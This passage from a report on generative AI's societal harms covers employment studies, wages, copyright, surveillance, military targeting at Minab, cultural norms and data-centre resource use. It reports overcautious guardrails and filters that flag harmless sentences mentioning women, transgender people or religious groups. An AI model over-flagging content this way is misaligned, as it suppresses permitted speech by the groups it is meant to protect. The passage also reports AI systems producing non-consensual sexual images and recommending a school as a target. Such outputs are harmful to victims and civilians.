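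In a hypothetical job with 20 tasks, the model alone speeds up six, it speeds up another eight only with extra software, and the other six aren't exposed.

| Weight *w* | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| 0.5 | (6 + 4) ÷ 20 | 50% |
| 1 | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 70% |

This example counts all tasks equally, whereas the original scores usually count core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. The national figures depend heavily on *w*. The share of American workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed was roughly 3% when *w* was 0, 19% when it was 0.5, and 49% when it was 1.

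These percentages measure exposure to AI and don't forecast job loss. A score of 50% doesn't mean that half the workers in an occupation will lose their jobs, or that the occupation has an even chance of disappearing. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they don't predict how fast employers will adopt AI.

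The score also leaves out how long each task takes. Two jobs can both score 30% on the strictest measure even if the six directly exposed tasks fill 4 hours of a 40-hour week in one and 32 hours in the other. Halving the time those tasks take would save 2 hours in the first job and 16 in the second.

The ratings are also fairly rough. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 65.6% of the time under the middle weighting, and many of the raters knew more about language models than about the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers scored surprisingly high on exposure because the method ignored how important each task is to the job. The ratings describe the models of 2023, so some of the extra software that raters had to imagine may now exist.

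Some researchers measure actual use instead of exposure. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts requests to Claude by the occupation they relate to. The two approaches can give different results for the same job. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

### Evidence on employment

Employment studies reach different results partly because they compare different groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared more and less exposed occupations using records from the American payroll company ADP. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, compared industries within states. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, tracked monthly employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard linked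 their survey to official records of Danish workers' pay and hours. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly American household survey to see whether new graduates were out of work.

| Study | Latest data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones |
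| *You're (not) Hired* | Ten quarters after ChatGPT's release | Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 down 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry-state groups |
| Bonin and colleagues | Late 2025 | Employment growth at firms that adopted AI 11% behind that of other firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No average effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours larger than 2% |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |

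The 19% figure compares employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment was therefore at 89% of its starting level in the more exposed group and 110% in the less exposed group, and 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

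The gap grew because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "displacement" only for people who already have jobs, so by their definition most of this decline isn't displacement. But a junior job that a company no longer fills because a system does the work is still a lost job. A taxonomy that counts only dismissals would leave out the change these studies find the most evidence for.

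Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the model. It didn't fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use the model for help, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This pattern is some of the best evidence that substitution contributes to the decline, since a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce it.

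The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this shrank the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. One explanation is that the pandemic disrupted young people's education and made graduates less attractive to employers. Another is that language models are best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

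The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points reversed that boom. The other 17 came after exposed occupations had returned to their earlier position, so it is less plausible that the whole decline was a return to normal.

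A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, and the uncertainty range for the survey figure includes zero. ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical American firms, so the 19% shortfall may not apply to the whole country. Using another national survey, the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found some decline among young workers in the most exposed occupations but little sign of widespread disruption.

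*You're (not) Hired* uses government records and finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. The speed raises doubt about whether ChatGPT caused the drop, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks, though some may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people. The paper estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

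#### Firms that adopted AI

Comparisons between adopters and non-adopters avoid some of these problems because they are based on who used the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is strong evidence that firms' own use of chatbots did not cause the decline up to the end of 2024.

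With almost another year of data, Bonin and colleagues found a growing gap. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 were 6% behind after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had hired less rather than laid people off. At adopting firms, employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

The two Danish results could both be right. Effects may have appeared only after 2024, and a decline at small workplaces might not show up in an average that includes large ones. But a small firm may adopt AI because it already expects to grow more slowly, and comparing it with its own past doesn't rule that out. Either way, adopters were too small to affect national employment much. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the employment decline in exposed industries to adoption.

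#### Unemployment and the wider economy

Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among young graduates in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. One might expect an increase if firms are hiring fewer young people. The researchers still found no significant increase when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, although including this group added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate.

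The result doesn't contradict the payroll studies, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline in exposed jobs mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as many students do, rather than to layoffs. A full account of harm to graduates would include what kind of job they eventually found and how much it paid.

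Studies of the whole workforce mostly find stability. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed after ChatGPT's release. A later Yale analysis, from October 2026, also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Some researchers find gains. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that average employment rose in more exposed sectors but fell where AI more directly replaced workers.

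These broad averages could easily miss a problem among young workers, since those aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. The evidence makes economy-wide job loss by mid-2026 unlikely. It also suggests that young people are having a harder time getting into exposed occupations, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Another way to measure displacement is to count layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 of these from May 2023 through October 2026.

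This count leaves out vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, even though most of the employment studies point to reduced hiring. It may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. Brookings points out that chief executives can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. Goldman's own model, as of June, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. The two figures measure different things, because the model also covers hiring and subtracts job gains, but the difference suggests that announced layoffs capture only part of the effect.

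Monthly counts are also erratic. Employers attributed 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks such announcements. In October they attributed 1,265 to AI, although businesses were still using it. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies may also change the reasons they give. By October, employers had cited market and economic conditions more often than AI for job cuts so far that year.

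Some layoffs are connected to AI even though no AI system takes over the work. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that the money for roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. If a company dismisses 100 people to pay for computer chips, they lose their income because of AI spending. This isn't labour displacement in the strict sense, and testing what the company's AI can do wouldn't detect it.

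Surveying workers avoids relying on companies' explanations for layoffs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI. But workers don't always know why an employer let them go, and a question about lost jobs misses people who were never hired.

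Layoffs may hurt a different age group from the hiring slowdown. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and older are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. An evaluator who looked only at young workers' employment would miss these losses.

#### Jobs that AI creates

Companies also need people to build data centres. Goldman estimates that employment in the construction work connected to them has grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. Subtracting the 208,000 announced layoffs from this estimate would not show how many jobs AI has created, because the estimate measures employment above a trend and covers a different period. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

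Even a correct net figure wouldn't show who gained and who lost. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A new job for an electrician at a data centre in Louisiana doesn't help a graphic designer in Chicago who can't pay the rent. The gains matter when judging AI's overall effect on the economy, but a record of harm should list them separately from the losses.

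### Lower pay and worse jobs

An employer can also keep all its workers and pay them less. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. In the occupations where people used Claude most, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant effect.

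This is almost the reverse of the payroll evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among young workers but little difference in base pay, and Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and commissions, so the American payroll study could have missed some losses in pay. But the Apollo comparison would also pick up anything else that slowed pay in those occupations after 2023. It's too early to say that employers are generally using AI to hold down wages.

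*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found a larger effect that may have been temporary. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to generative AI was associated with wages about 17.5% lower in 2023. The estimated loss for 2024 was about 10%, but it wasn't statistically significant. Workers may have moved to other jobs or learned new skills, or the first estimate may have been too high.

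Pay is only one part of job quality. Brookings cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that exposure to AI increased working hours and reduced employees' satisfaction. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, by contrast, chatbot users listed greater job satisfaction among the benefits, especially where employers encouraged them to use the tools. People who like chatbots are more likely to use them, so these answers may not represent workers who have to use AI against their wishes.

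An evaluator would also need to know what happens to the time that AI saves, because that can make a job better or worse without changing its hours or pay. In the Danish workplaces with the most support for chatbots, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. A customer service agent who uses that hour to help people with unusual problems may find the job more interesting, but if the employer fills it with more angry callers, the job gets worse even as the company's output rises.

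Some workers do better. Danish chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other employed workers. But too few switched to raise average earnings, and chatbots may not have caused the gains, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for a better job.

The decline in junior hiring could also cause a shortage of skilled workers later. Junior programmers learn to design larger systems by fixing simple bugs, so a company that gives those bugs to AI saves money now but may have fewer experienced programmers in ten years. This harm would be cumulative and hard to trace to any one employer, since each can still hope to recruit people trained elsewhere.

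### Creative work and copyright

The employment studies provide little evidence about illustrators, novelists and musicians, many of whom are self-employed. The main analysis of ADP payroll data covers only full-time employees, so it does not capture a magazine buying fewer pictures from freelancers. To measure lost commissions, researchers would need something like invoices or records from freelance marketplaces.

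Devaluation of human work is even harder to measure. Prices for illustrations can fall because generators have increased the supply, even if people admire human artists as much as ever. Solaiman and colleagues suggest surveying how people feel about AI-generated images. An experiment could test devaluation more directly by showing buyers the same picture and telling only half of them that a person drew it. If the buyers who were told would pay more, they still value human authorship itself, and researchers could repeat the test to see whether that value declines.

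Writers can also lose opportunities even when readers still prefer their work. For example, when magazines closed their submission portals because of machine-written stories, human authors could not submit either.

Unlicensed use of creators' work happens when a developer collects training data, before anyone uses the model. Solaiman and colleagues still place it in the societal half of their scheme, along with the lost income and damaged reputations that can follow. Outsiders find it hard to establish whether a model's training data included a particular drawing. Researchers depend on the developer to disclose it, on tools that search the data, or on extraction tests like those for privacy leaks. Creators can sometimes opt out, but this protects them only if developers respect their choice.

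In the United States, the legality of such training depends largely on "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) summarises the main rulings. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal service Westlaw to train a rival search tool. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains unsettled.

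Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

These rulings don't settle whether creators have suffered harm. If a court finds fair use, the developer owes nothing for the copying, but an illustrator may still have lost clients to the resulting model. A developer could also infringe the copyright in a forgotten manual without costing its author any money. Copyright protects particular works rather than a general style, so an artist may have no claim when a generator produces new pictures that look similar to theirs. Taxonomies should therefore record legal violations and lost income separately.

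### Is a productivity gain a harm?

If AI lets a company produce the same work with fewer people, the economy as a whole may be better off. Suppose a design firm pays $20,000 a year for an image generator and lays off two illustrators who earned $50,000 each. It saves $80,000 a year. One illustrator finds an equally well-paid job after three months and so loses $12,500. The other immediately takes a job that pays $35,000 and loses $15,000 in the first year.

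The firm gains more than the illustrators lose. It could pay them the full $27,500 and still be $52,500 ahead for the year. Unless it does, both illustrators are worse off, and the second will keep losing money. If harm is an outcome that damages people or their interests, this harms the two illustrators despite the net gain, and benefits the firm's owners and perhaps clients who pay lower prices.

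Calling a loss of income a harm doesn't mean that anybody acted wrongly or that a regulator should prevent it. One might still object that this makes ordinary competition harmful, since an illustrator who wins a client by drawing better pictures also takes income from a rival, and few people would want that in a taxonomy of harms. These losses differ in severity, however. A person who loses one client can usually look for another, whereas thousands of illustrators who lose work at the same time will be competing for the few commissions left. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording the size of each loss, how long it lasts and how many people share it.

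It is harder to say who is harmed when a company stops hiring. No graduate can know that a particular firm would have offered them a job, and incident databases seldom record the loss because there is no visible event. Researchers can still compare employment across ages and occupations to identify the group that lost opportunities, which in this case is young people entering the occupation.

Compensation can reduce the harm while keeping the productivity gain. Solaiman and colleagues discuss retraining and an "automation tax", which could pay for the retraining and slow the introduction of systems that replace workers. The tax could also slow innovation and wage growth, and governments would have to distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive. One image generator can do both, for example if a firm uses it to help its own designers and stops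 hiring freelancers.

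## Harms of inequality, abuse, concentrated power and environmental damage

The remaining societal categories in Solaiman and colleagues' scheme cover inequality and abuse, the concentration of authority, and the environment. Many of the people harmed in these categories are *affected third parties*, people harmed by a system they did not choose to use. A woman whose face appears in a generated sexual picture may never have used the system that produced it, and a farmer whose well runs low near a data centre may never have used the systems that run there. An evaluator who studies only a product's users will miss these people.

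### Filters that suppress the groups they should protect

AI developers use pretraining filters to remove material before a model learns from it, and guardrails, which are often separate models, to screen prompts and answers while people use a product. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. A list of sexual terms removes sex education along with pornography, and a list of slurs removes posts by people who have reclaimed a slur.

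Filters based on machine learning make similar mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on group names. They tended to flag replies that argued against hate speech, as well as harmless descriptions containing words such as "Jews" or "Muslims", which can include posts by members of those groups. But they missed coded hate speech that named no group, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ or disabled people.

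*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows how often a list of sexual terms and the three guardrails flagged sentences that mention each group.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
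| List of sexual terms | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This explains why even the rates for men are so high, and it means the rates don't show what share of all web sentences about each group a developer would lose. The rates also don't isolate the effect of naming a group. If more of the sentences about women come from pornographic advertisements, even a perfectly accurate filter would flag sentences about women more often. One of the filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it lacked the relevant vocabulary.

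Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences to check whether the flags were justified. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The figures for ordinary flagged text could be much lower, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services, so no filter setting would have satisfied both concerns.

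An audit like this can't show the damage to a community, because that damage appears only when the system is in use. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer participants discussed a system that removes sexually explicit images from social media. They said that creators learn to censor themselves before posting and can't contest a removal if they don't know what triggered it. Young people who depend on such spaces for company may become isolated. These are participants' concerns rather than measurements, and self-censorship is hard to measure because removal figures don't include pictures that nobody posts. Removals could fall each month because the people affected have stopped posting, which would make the filter seem to be improving. Platforms could look for this by comparing what people post before and after a change to the filter.

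Most of this research concerns social media. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that researchers have studied excessive moderation by generative systems much less.

### Exclusion by language

A test can show that a model answers less accurately in one language than another, but whether this excludes anyone depends on what alternatives they have.

Suppose 10,000 speakers of a minority language ask a benefits office's chatbot for help, and 20% get a wrong answer. While the office still has a telephone line, 1,800 of those 2,000 call it and get the right answer, leaving 200 without it. If the office then closes the line to save money, all 2,000 may go without, ten times as many, although the model's error rate hasn't changed. Solaiman and colleagues recommend repeating tests of unequal performance when a developer adapts a system for high-risk work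 such as medical advice or election information. Someone evaluating a public service would also need to know how many people abandon an application and whether they can still reach a person.

When a model answers poorly in their language, some people will switch to English. Solaiman and colleagues count the pressure to switch as a harm in itself, since it further excludes those who don't know English. Switching also hides the problem, because complaints and usage data will then come mostly from people who could switch. Laboratory tests can miss the problem too, because they tend to cover widely spoken languages with a lot of digital text more than others. Evaluators are therefore least likely to check the languages in which a model is likely to perform worst.

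### Why inclusion without consent can be a harm

Collecting more data from an excluded group can help remedy its exclusion, but Solaiman and colleagues warn that inclusion without consent can also harm people, for example through surveillance and exploitation. Recordings of an Indigenous language may improve a model's score in that language, but they could also let a company sell imitations of the community's stories, or let a government transcribe telephone calls that its officers previously couldn't understand.

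The main reason to count the use of recordings against speakers' wishes as a separate harm is that a scheme which counts only exclusion treats every additional recording as progress. The developer's test score rises and the gap between languages narrows, but the evaluation does not record that the speakers refused. A community also has an interest in controlling its sacred or private material, even if nobody has misused it yet. Losing that control is a harm under a definition that includes damage to people's interests.

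Consent is hard to establish for a whole language. A council of elders may refuse while a young speaker who lives far away wants a translation tool, and honoring the council's refusal would deny the speaker that tool. Solaiman and colleagues support a right of refusal and call for the meaningful involvement of community members and the owners of cultural material, but this doesn't settle who should decide when they disagree. A taxonomy can avoid deciding for them by recording the two harms separately, so that an evaluator could report both that a system works badly for some speakers and that its developer used other speakers' recordings without permission.

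Testing the model may show that it reproduces a particular story or uses a particular dialect, but evaluators have to consult the community to learn whether anyone agreed to that.

### Sexual images made without consent

A user of an image generator may need only an ordinary social media photograph to make a sexual image of someone, and that person may not know the tool exists. Once the user shares the image, deleting the original doesn't remove the copies, and the person may have to explain it to an employer or classmates. Showing that the image is fake doesn't necessarily end the harm, because the humiliation and harassment don't depend on anyone believing it. For this reason, Solaiman and colleagues want regulation to cover generated images that don't accurately show a person's body.

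Women and girls suffer more of this abuse than men and boys, and race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion also affect who experiences it. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced more than 110 non-consensual images a minute, far faster than a victim could find and report them one by one. This rate doesn't measure the number of victims, since a thousand images could show a thousand women or only one. The severity of the harm and the best response depend on how many people are shown.

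Before release, evaluators can test whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph, and they can search its training data for abusive material. They can't always use ordinary methods for abusive images of children, because keeping these images for reference or training a detection model on them is often illegal, even for evaluators. Specialist bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection therefore do some of this work within the relevant law.

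Testing a model can't show what happened to the person in the picture. Solaiman and colleagues think evaluators should establish consent with that person directly, but they warn that trauma can resurface throughout life, so a survey that asks victims to describe the images could hurt them again. Figures based on complaints are likely to understate the number of victims because they omit anyone who stays silent or hasn't discovered the picture.

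### Surveillance

Governments and companies have long been able to collect more messages than their staff could read. Language models remove much of that limit because they can summarise or sort text in bulk. In a hypothetical example, police use a model to screen a million messages, 100 of which concern a planned attack. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Officers then receive 90 useful messages and 9,999 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the people they investigate have done nothing wrong.

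An evaluator could measure this error rate by testing the system on sample messages, and the developer could reduce it. But if the government were looking for critics instead of attackers, a lower error rate would not make the system less harmful, because the government would find more critics.

To judge that harm, an evaluator needs to know whom the authorities are watching and what they do with the results. Solaiman and colleagues note that secrecy and non-disclosure agreements often hide this information. They suggest counting devices sold or systems deployed, which they call a brute-force measure. Such a count can show that surveillance is spreading, but one system that monitors a whole country would count the same as one that monitors a car park.

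### Military targeting and the Minab school

The 2026 war in Iran is the best-known recent case of AI in military use. The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on February 28. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven works. The system combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders can now ask for a ranked list of targets, such as radar stations in order of importance, and the system can produce new lists within minutes of an attack. Human officers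 are supposed to review every target.

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died.

#### What is established and what is disputed

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had attributed the strike to a US Tomahawk missile. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base, but satellite images showed that a fence was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had a painted sports field.

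The US government has not published a final account. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Officers could still have aimed at the school because their outdated records called it military.

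AI's part in the strike is disputed. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Later reports gave the software a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. A French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, says that Pentagon investigators listed excessive use of Maven among the causes, along with bad intelligence and old images.

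There is also evidence that people ignored a correct warning from software. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. It adds that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck that intelligence.

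These accounts can all be partly true. An old record could have led the software to recommend the building, and officers in a hurry could have accepted the recommendation despite an alert. But the accounts come largely from unnamed sources describing an unpublished investigation, and they don't show how much difference Maven made.

#### Why the case is hard to classify

The strike may not belong in a taxonomy of generative AI. Claude is a generative model, but Maven also contains databases and image-recognition software. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. None of these reports specifically attributes the choice of the school to Claude.

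Whether a harmful event counts as an AI incident also depends on the definition. Hoffmann and Frase's definition requires a harm that would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American planners used outdated maps and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. If officers in 2026 would have chosen the school from the same outdated records without AI, the strike does not meet Hoffmann and Frase's definition. It could still meet the OECD's, which includes harm that an AI system led to indirectly.

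Solaiman and colleagues' scheme offers two plausible categories for the strike. As a military use, it belongs under concentration of authority, but if officers trusted a recommendation they should have checked, the fault was overreliance. An analyst who chose only one category would miss part of the explanation.

#### What a test could have found

Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those results are worrying for a targeting system, but they do little to explain Minab, because software could correctly recognise a building and still attach a label that was ten years out of date. A better test would have included sites that had changed from military to civilian use and checked whether the system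 compared its records with recent images.

Other evidence, such as how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one, can come only from military operations. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review the intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on protecting civilians, thought that checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat this error faster.

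AI might also help prevent such errors. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If the software flags old records and officers act on the flags, fewer civilians may die. In the Minab case, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored the flags.

A developer has limited power over these harms. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that developers restrict surveillance and weapons uses when they release a system. Klare reports that the US military barred Anthropic from providing services because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI and other companies have been recruited to replace it. A company can keep its own model out of uses it objects to, but a government with other suppliers can continue them.

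### One culture's norms in a global product

Companies in a few countries build models that people use everywhere, and those models reflect choices about what is polite, offensive or dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues worry that this lets one culture decide what is acceptable in others. Developers can't avoid making such choices, so the harm comes from the lack of alternatives and the loss of local practices rather than from the choices themselves.

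The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited differ in the kinds of risk they flag. Llama-Guard uses 14 risk categories based on Meta's usage policy. On sentences that none of the pretraining filters had flagged, 34.7% of its "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property and 33.9% concerned privacy. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 22.8% concerned politically sensitive topics. A small company in another country that installs either guardrail also adopts its developer's decisions about what counts as a risk.

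All three guardrails, including the Chinese one, flagged mentions of Western Europeans less often than average. The Chinese guardrail also flagged mentions of East Asians unusually often, at 82.7%, so the pattern is not simply that each guardrail protects its maker's own region. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the similarity between the guardrails as a sign of homogenisation rather than of where the developers are based.

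Evaluators can also give a model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and see whose answers it matches. But this method treats each country as one culture, so a model could match the average respondent in India and still fail to reflect the views of most of India's religious and linguistic minorities. Even a perfect match would describe only the model's answers. To show that the model had imposed anything on its users, researchers would have to find people changing their language, writing or habits after they started using it, and separate that change from the influence of films, schools and social media.

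### Who can build, run and benefit

Most universities and most countries lack the money and computing power to train an advanced model. Solaiman and colleagues cite data showing that the United States, the European Union and China are the main centres of AI activity, and within the United States that activity is concentrated in coastal cities. Other organisations can use a finished model, but they depend on whoever controls its price and terms of access.

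Using a model can also cost more in some languages than in others. Companies usually charge developers by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a model often needs more tokens for a language that was rare in its training data. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a clinic serving speakers of the second language pays three times as much to process it. Evaluators can measure this difference by counting tokens, but they would need evidence from clinics to learn whether the price kept anyone from using the model.

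Restricting access to a model for safety reasons can increase inequality. Anthropic, for example, shared Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking skills, only with selected partners. A hospital or small software company outside that group couldn't use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, though it may have benefited if a partner repaired software that both used. The restriction may still have been right, because a general release would have given criminals access too. But an evaluator who recorded only the reduced risk of misuse would leave out the harm to defenders who had no access.

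Solaiman and colleagues suggest first listing the resources that matter, such as computing power, technical details and permission to audit a model, and then tracking who has them by sector and region. This measures opportunity and has to be combined with data on outcomes. A country with no large AI laboratory may still gain a great deal from cheap translation, while one that hosts data centres may receive few jobs and little of the profit.

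### Energy figures and local damage

Weidinger and colleagues class measuring the energy a model uses to answer questions as a capability test, because this energy use can indicate later environmental effects. But total consumption also depends on how many answers the model gives. If a developer halves the energy per answer and the number of answers triples, total consumption rises by 50%.

Even an accurate total doesn't show the effect on a particular town. The invented figures below describe two data centres that each use 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 11.4 megawatts.

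| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the local grid | 200 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
| Share of it the data centre uses | 6% | 76% |
| Cooling water per kilowatt-hour | 0.2 litres | 1.8 litres |
| Cooling water per year | 20 million litres | 180 million litres |
| Spare local water supply per year | 2,000 million litres | 300 million litres |
| Share of it the data centre uses | 1% | 60% |

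Running the same model to answer the same questions would use a small share of Town A's electricity and water, but could force Town B to build a power line or restrict watering. Annual averages can also hide peaks in demand, such as on hot afternoons, when a data centre may need the most cooling just as residents turn on their air conditioners.

Standard emissions accounts don't solve this problem. They divide a company's greenhouse gases into those it emits directly (Scope 1), those from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and those from its supply chain and the use of its products (Scope 3). Solaiman and colleagues want Scope 3 figures to cover a system's whole life, including its deployment. That would give a better estimate of the effect on the climate, which is the same wherever a tonne of carbon dioxide is emitted. But water shortages are local, so a litre saved in a rainy region doesn't refill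 a reservoir in a dry one. A company could also pay for a wind farm in another region and report lower emissions without freeing any capacity on Town B's grid.

An evaluator would need the data centre's hourly electricity demand, its monthly water use and the local utilities' records to establish local harm, preferably from before and after it opened. These records would also help separate the data centre's effects from those of a drought or a growing population. Even with them, it may be impossible to say how much of the damage, such as Town B's water shortage, a particular model caused, because one building can run many models along with email and video services.

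## Coding the cause, the victim and the severity of reported incidents

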